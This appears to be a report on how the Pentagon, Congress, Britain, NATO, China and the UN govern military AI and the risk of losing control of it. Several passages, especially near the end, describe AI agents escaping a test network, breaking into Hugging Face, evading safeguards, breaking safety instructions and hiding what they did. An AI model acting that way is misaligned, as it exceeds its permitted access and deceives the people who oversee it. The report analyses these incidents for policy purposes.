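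The sentence about accepting "imperfect alignment" is in a passage headed "Speed Wins". In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the "impacts" of imperfect alignment. The memorandum says "risks" instead of "impacts", though he may not have meant anything by the change. The comparison is reasonable, because delay can also lead to deaths. But the answer depends on how large each risk is, and the memorandum estimates neither. It also doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that drafts letters and a program that picks out targets.

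The practical instructions matter more than that sentence. The AI office has to measure how quickly the leading projects deliver, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two measures. A targeting aid that looks for camouflage netting instead of rocket launchers could score well on speed and use as long as officers trusted it. Only the measure of mission impact might reveal the error, and perhaps only after the aid had led to several mistaken strikes on water tankers.

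Suppliers must also be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a main criterion when buying models. If testers needed six weeks to examine a model, they would have to get it before its release or let it go into use before they had finished. Frequent updates do have safety benefits, since a new model may correct an old one's faults. But a new model can also behave differently from the one the testers approved, which makes much of their evidence out of date.

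The memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth promising to blow up such barriers, which he wanted the department to treat as operational risks.

On paper, the board's power to grant waivers is very wide, because the ethical principles, the six tenets and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons are all department policy, not statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons, but much military AI is software that never becomes a major weapons programme. There seems to be no public list of the waivers it has granted, and they may have done no more than speed up approvals for office software.

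Hegseth also replaced three oversight bodies with a single "Action Group" under Emil Michael, the research chief, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The three bodies dealt with innovation, so closing them probably did little to weaken safety checks directly, but it gave one official more power. By May, Michael was telling senators that he oversaw the AI office, DARPA and the centre that manages the department's test facilities, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He said this would reduce duplication. He is also responsible for getting AI to the troops quickly, so he now oversees both that effort and many of the people and ranges needed to test the technology.

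The strategy kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed what it covers. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He told the AI office to revise all its existing guidance to match. The passage does not mention whether a system works or who answers for it, which were the main concerns of the 2022 plan.

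### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

While the Pentagon was starting to prioritise speed, Congress passed a law requiring it to consider much more advanced AI. On 31 July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. That December Congress enacted a revised version in the defence act for fiscal 2026, as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

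| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| First duty | Analyse the path towards AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to preserve human decision making and prevent misuse |
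| Human override | Not mentioned | Assess whether people could override AI, and by what means |
| Money | New ways of paying, such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad estimate of needs |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The final version is stronger from a safety researcher's point of view. The committee Rounds proposed would mostly have studied AGI and planned how to adopt it, while the committee in the law must also work out in advance how the department would test, govern and override an AGI system.

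The section doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control, although the duty to study human override partly addresses loss of control. Congress also left itself leeway by requiring the guardrails to preserve "appropriate" human decisions only "to the extent practical", loose wording similar to that of Directive 3000.09. Dropping the definition of AGI may have been wise, because nobody agrees on one, but it lets the committee decide that a worrying system is not advanced enough for it to consider.

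The committee must also track what adversaries are doing, including any attempt to build AGI, and prepare defences against it. It must consider how advanced AI would affect commanders in the field. These duties reflect concern about rivals at least as much as concern about safety, and that probably helped the provision pass.

Its members are among the Pentagon's most senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the AI office. The director of operational testing and the under secretary for policy, who helps to review autonomous weapons, are not on the list, but the secretary of defense may add either of them.

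Sections 1533 and 6603 of the same act deal with assessing AI models and testing them before purchase. They are less ambitious than the committee on future AGI, but could have more effect on what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy now. A chatbot like the one that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship would also be a more natural subject for these sections than for the committee.

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are in a statute, but it could waive the department's own rules for carrying them out. The duties' effect also depends heavily on whether the assessments cover alignment as well as reliability, as CNAS wants.

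### Has the committee done anything?

The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In early March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called it "nascent" and reported that Senator Jim Banks wanted it to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and study what sabotage of a frontier model might look like. His questions were about China and did not cover the rules for America's own systems.

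No public report seems to show that the committee has met, or even that Hegseth formally created it. Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, is by law one of the committee's members. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, does not mention the committee. In it, he wrote that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and that users of GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents.

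The Pentagon may have met the deadline without saying so. Section 1535 does not require it to announce the committee or publish minutes, and a group this senior might well meet in secret. The first required disclosure is a report to the armed services and appropriations committees by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part that the Pentagon must publish. If the Pentagon's committee began on time, it should have met at least three times by then. The arrangement expires at the end of 2027, so a late start would use up much of the time available.

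Outsiders also find it harder to see who is in charge. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the AI office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy after the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Earlier versions had named more officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the software that officials had partly blamed for the strike on the school at Minab. An anonymous source told Vincent that the system's programme director had left the role and that several other senior posts were empty.

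Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said that reorganising was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". GAO's criticism of the working council was similar. Both criticisms matter because a rule does little good when nobody can tell who has to carry it out.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public argument about the limits of military AI began over the terms of a contract. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. In his strategy the following January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add language allowing "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

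In February, Michael told technology executives at the White House that the armed forces wanted the companies' models on both unclassified and classified networks, according to a Russian account on Mail.ru of a Reuters report. The uses would include planning missions and aiming weapons. OpenAI agreed to lift some of its restrictions for GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models to aim weapons autonomously or to conduct surveillance inside the United States.

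By the end of the month the Pentagon was threatening to blacklist Anthropic. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija*. The law behind such designations is mainly about adversaries who might use equipment bought by the armed forces to spy on or sabotage them. The Pentagon was using it against an American company that had openly refused to sell its product for certain uses.

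Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked it, finding that the government had probably punished the company for disagreeing in public. In April an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation under another law stand while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an essay hostile to the Pentagon's use of AI, fairly calls the results of the company's efforts "mixed". Neither decision settled whether a supplier may put conditions on how the military uses its AI.

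On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use other companies' AI on its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and Google's contract reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon had obtained roughly the terms it wanted. Its dispute with Anthropic was still going on in October.

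The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress makes the laws of war binding on American forces, and the president and his officials answer to voters, while a company's executives do not. A commander cannot plan an operation around a supplier who might object halfway through. The Pentagon can also argue that Directive 3000.09 already regulates autonomous weapons, so it does not need a second set of rules from a contractor.

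Anthropic defended the weapons restriction by saying that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency may lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about someone, and AI can cheaply combine them into a picture of that person's whole life, for millions of people at once.

The first restriction rests on a claim about safety that tests could in principle settle, and it would no longer be needed if models became reliable enough. The second rests on a judgment about political power, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. The Pentagon's reply about democratic authority is stronger against the second restriction than the first, because a law can permit a weapon without making it work. Directive 3000.09 does require testing of such weapons, but the Pentagon could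 rewrite or waive it.

The designation is also hard to justify on the Pentagon's own reasoning. If officials disliked Anthropic's terms, they could have bought from someone else, as they did in May. Barring contractors from using Anthropic's models as well suggests they wanted to discourage other suppliers from setting similar limits. Officials might reply that a model trained to refuse certain orders could fail at a critical moment anywhere in the supply chain. That concern is fair, but testing the model for such refusals would address it more directly than banning the company.

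The other companies may have kept some restraints. Joe Larson, an OpenAI vice president and former Pentagon official, said his company's military chatbot pairs powerful tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions", according to Savage Minds. Safeguards built into a model can remain even when the contract permits any lawful use. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has the right to have them removed.

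### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed rules for the companies the Pentagon does buy from. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

The companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. The companies would also have to report thefts and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate.

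The bill covers more than the spies and disloyal employees its title suggests. Companies would also have to report when a model had evaded safeguards, taken autonomous actions that nobody had prompted, or behaved in other concerning ways. They would have seven days to report a problem after discovering that it was material. This would make something close to what researchers call misalignment reportable, under a name any security officer would understand. In March, CNAS had similarly described a misaligned model as an insider with trusted access.

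When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a law like this would probably have required the company to tell the Pentagon within days, but it would not have prevented the attack. The bill also relies on companies to recognise what is material and to admit it, although a false report to a major customer carries its own risks. Because the duty applies only to contractors, a company that the Pentagon had banned would presumably not have to report anything.

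The two senators gave different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks talked about adversaries trying to steal American technology. A bill that addresses both concerns has a better chance of passing than one that depends on fear of losing control of AI. But its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it, alone or as part of another law, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

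### AGI and the fiscal 2027 defence act

Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, wanted to go well beyond section 1535. In June he submitted an amendment to the House version of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the AI office (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

Staff there would define levels of AGI by capabilities including strategic deception, acting on its own and helping to build more powerful AI. They would hold war games about AI crises and write response plans detailing how the Pentagon would work with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. They would also look for gaps in the department's legal powers. This is close to the emergency planning that researchers who study loss of control have asked for.

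The amendment also has a much more competitive side. A special unit would track China's progress towards AGI and look for weaknesses in Chinese AI that America could exploit. The office would also have to assess the value of a secret, centralised Pentagon project to build AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had warned that such a project might provoke China into attacking it. The office could reach the same conclusion, since the amendment requires only an assessment and includes geopolitical considerations among the things to examine.

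Harrigan at least addressed the shortage of staff that GAO had found elsewhere in the office. Half the technical staff would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related subject. The office would have to set standards for expertise in safety and alignment research, and report every year how many posts it had filled. All generals and admirals would take a course that included the alignment and control problems relevant to military work.

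The House Rules Committee chooses which submitted amendments get a floor vote, and the House and Senate must then agree on a final text. The amendment is therefore good evidence that a member of Congress took AGI seriously in June 2026, but not that Congress as a whole did. Rounds's proposal got through the same process the year before, but only after negotiators took AGI out of its name and widened its subject.

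### The accord and the task force

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

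Anthropic was among the signatories, so one part of the government was relying on the company to help keep AI safe while another still treated it as a supply-chain risk. Both positions can hold, since a company might build its models carefully and still be a difficult supplier. But together they make the designation look more like a dispute over terms than a finding about security.

To carry out the accord, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He may allow the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation that would set standards for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, which writes rules and can fine or expel its members. Clayton knows this model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission,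 which supervises the brokers' organisation, in Trump's first term. But the law requires most brokers to join, and an AI version without similar backing could do little to a company that left.

Putting the intelligence chief in charge continues the shift from safety to security. His agencies know about theft, espionage and foreign models, and he can see secret test results that a civilian regulator might not be allowed to see. But the agencies have less reason to publish what they find than a civilian regulator would. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, has proposed that the task force's priorities include talks with China and the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

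The accord covers how companies control the models they build, and it will remain voluntary unless Congress legislates. The Pentagon still decides how the armed forces test and use those models. Its steering committee has to report on this at the end of January 2027, and by then Democrats will be running the congressional committees that receive the report.

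## NATO, Britain, China and the United Nations

The US Congress appears to be the only legislature that has ordered its defence ministry to prepare for AGI. Other armed forces share the American military's concerns about failures in ordinary military software, and some have written similar rules. Outside the United States, though, civilian bodies have done most of the official work on loss of control over AI.

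### Britain: who has to check what

In June 2022, the month the Pentagon issued its plan for responsible AI, the UK Ministry of Defence published a defence AI strategy and a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy compares AI to electricity. People planning a major new system think first about what it should do rather than whether electricity is safe. The ministry wanted its staff to approach AI the same way, exploring ambitious ideas and dealing with the dangers during design and testing.

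The policy's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also lists "unpredictability" among the main challenges, because a system may behave unexpectedly in new settings or as it continues to learn. Under the policy, weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising in real time or setting limits beforehand, because a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles, for example, may have to fire faster than a person can react.

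In practice, that allows much of what the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows. The ministry added that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because the government later declined a House of Lords committee's request to define such weapons.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned about extreme risks, commented on drafts of the ministry's strategy and recommended an advisory panel on such risks from AI in defence. The ministry already had an AI ethics panel, but it had no part in the ministry's policies on AI safety or autonomous weapons.

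The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) turned the principles into duties. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, so it would apply to a British version of the artillery targeting aid.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project, and after major changes | Project team, with senior leaders reviewing the risks | Take legal advice, assess ethical risks and rate what remains after precautions |
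| Approval, minor or moderate risk | The part of the ministry running the project | Oversee it at that level |
| Approval, major risk | A department-wide body, such as the investment committee | Oversee it for the whole of defence |
| Approval, severe or critical risk | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers | Decide whether it goes ahead |
| Before use | Engineers and a separate verification team | Analyse hazards, test the full range of intended conditions, and show safe behaviour outside them |
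| Handover | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer | Understand and accept the risk |
| In use | The organisation using the system | Monitor it, and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds |
| Every year | Each organisation's executive board | Send the second permanent secretary a statement of assurance, backed by evidence |

Some of these rules could help testers catch a program that looks for camouflage netting instead of rocket launchers. The ministry wants testers to collect their verification data separately from the training data where possible. In a passage on artificial training data, it also warns that AI can pick up on different features from those a person would notice.

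The rules also require anyone who uses AI to produce a document to say so in it, and an expert should check AI output that supports a risky decision. The ministry itself disclosed that AI had helped to write the foreword. A similar label on the American report that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo might have made American officers more suspicious. But the rules exempt common office tools when the risk is low, and an analyst in a hurry may not recognise a risky use.

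JSP 936 does not mention misalignment or loss of control. It requires staff to reject AI that they cannot assure well enough, whereas the Pentagon has been able to waive its own testing rules since January 2026. However, JSP 936 is Ministry of Defence policy, not law. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply need only understand the risk and plan how to comply.

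The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that the policy covers all uses of AI in defence (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025), which slightly overstates its reach, given the exemptions. By then each major part of the ministry had appointed its responsible officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The UK Ministry of Defence's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), assesses how far its organisations have put responsible AI into practice, but not the wider effects of using AI.

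In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examined practical difficulties in applying the directive. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a military ethics tool. Britain also seems to have no public equivalent of GAO's count of unfinished tasks at the Pentagon, so it is hard to say whether the Ministry of Defence or the Pentagon follows its own rules better.

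### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six principles in its first AI strategy in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves, closely resembles the Pentagon's 2020 principle of the same name.

When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it distinguished narrow AI from frontier models and called the safety concerns about new AI "significant, particularly for military use". It did not explain which concerns it meant, and the next paragraph of the strategy is about disinformation. NATO also called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI and a better understanding of existing public and private AI safety bodies.

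Neither public summary mentions misalignment or loss of control. The full text of the revision may be more specific, but Breaking Defense (2024) reported that NATO had not released it.

The principles are political commitments without penalties, and each country can apply them through its own procedures. Buying decisions may do more than the principles to make allied forces alike. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, after a procurement process of only about six months.

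### What Chinese writers worry about

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of their complaints would have been familiar at the Pentagon. They wrote that China's armed forces lacked good military data and adequate testing, and that commanders could not yet rely on AI systems.

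CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that many also feared AI could escalate a conflict rapidly and uncontrollably, possibly to nuclear war. People could lose control of a crisis in this way even if every machine did exactly what its makers intended.

The articles are good evidence that such worries were acceptable in Chinese defence journals, but weaker evidence of what the armed forces do, because a researcher may stress a weakness to get money for fixing it. They also predate ChatGPT, though in July 2025 the military newspaper PLA Daily still warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately.

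Some Chinese civilian scientists go much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, joined Bengio and Hinton in calling for limits on AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems acquiring resources, replicating themselves and trying to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is more explicit about this risk than the British directive, JSP 936, or NATO's summaries. But it is guidance for civilian developers and users, and China has published no military equivalent that would show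 whether its armed forces share this concern.

### Agreements on military AI

Governments have made several joint statements on military AI since 2023. None of those in the table is legally binding. REAIM, short for "Responsible AI in the Military Domain", is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began.

| Date | Agreement | United States | China | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
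| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Joined | Joined | Responsible military use in general |
| November 2023 | US-led political declaration | Joined | Did not join | Oversight and reliability of military AI, including weapons |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Joined | Declined | Military AI, nuclear decisions, and misuse to spread weapons of mass destruction |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | Joined | Joined | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
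| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Declined | Declined | Human responsibility for weapons, testing and training |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi dialogue and incident channel, Washington | Joined | Joined | Testing of advanced models, serious incidents |

More than 50 countries endorsed the political declaration. It says senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of AI, and armed forces should test each system for a defined purpose and be able to switch it off. Much of this extends the Pentagon's rules to other countries. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

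Biden and Xi then agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Their statement also covers only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because AI had misread a radar signal would still be keeping the promise.

Support for the summits has fallen. About 60 countries backed the documents from The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the third. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their rivals do not. This is the race argument again. Tension between Washington and its European allies probably discouraged some governments too.

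None of the summit documents deals with loss of control in the researchers' sense. The provisions for switching systems off come closest, but they rest on the assumption that a system will not resist.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the second summit. At the summit, the leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

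On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected each government to alert the other to serious incidents.

The incident channel could be the most useful part. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials answered the call and believed what they were told. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

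The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

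The published Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks do not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the American government had not yet published its own account and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The evidence for the military promise is therefore a television interview with a treasury secretary, and neither government seems to have issued a text.

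Even if both leaders made the promise, "involved" and "major" can be interpreted very broadly. An officer who approves every target within seconds is still involved in the decision. The September dialogue may be closer to the researchers' concerns, because tests of advanced models can include checks for signs of misalignment. It is unclear whether its experts had met by the November deadline or had only prepared for the leaders' summit.

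### The United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what a weapon does. NATO has said it will follow the principles, but they are not binding. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one participant can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on such weapons. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.

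Loss of control came up at the United Nations Security Council. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Council that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but a briefing does not commit its members to anything, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

Two days earlier, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published its first report. Bengio co-chairs the panel, which has 40 members. He said three conditions can lead to loss of control: a misaligned objective, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he said all three had occurred together that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory.

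The targeting aid meets only the first condition, because a program that marks vehicles can do little else to pursue its objective. OpenAI's agents could attack computers and could reach real ones from their test network.

The panel drew two lessons from the break-in and similar incidents. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The one it considered more serious was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own objectives, deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards might then fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. Panel member Qinghua Lu recommended incident reporting, independent audits and several layers of protection, as in aviation and medicine, but warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

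Asharq Al-Awsat opens by presenting the incidents as proof that people cannot keep advanced AI under control. The panel was more careful and did not predict a large-scale loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

The UN panel's advice on AI does not bind governments, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 with a mandate limited to non-military AI. Its experts can study how AI agents got out of a company's test network, but the same agents in a military headquarters would fall outside that mandate.
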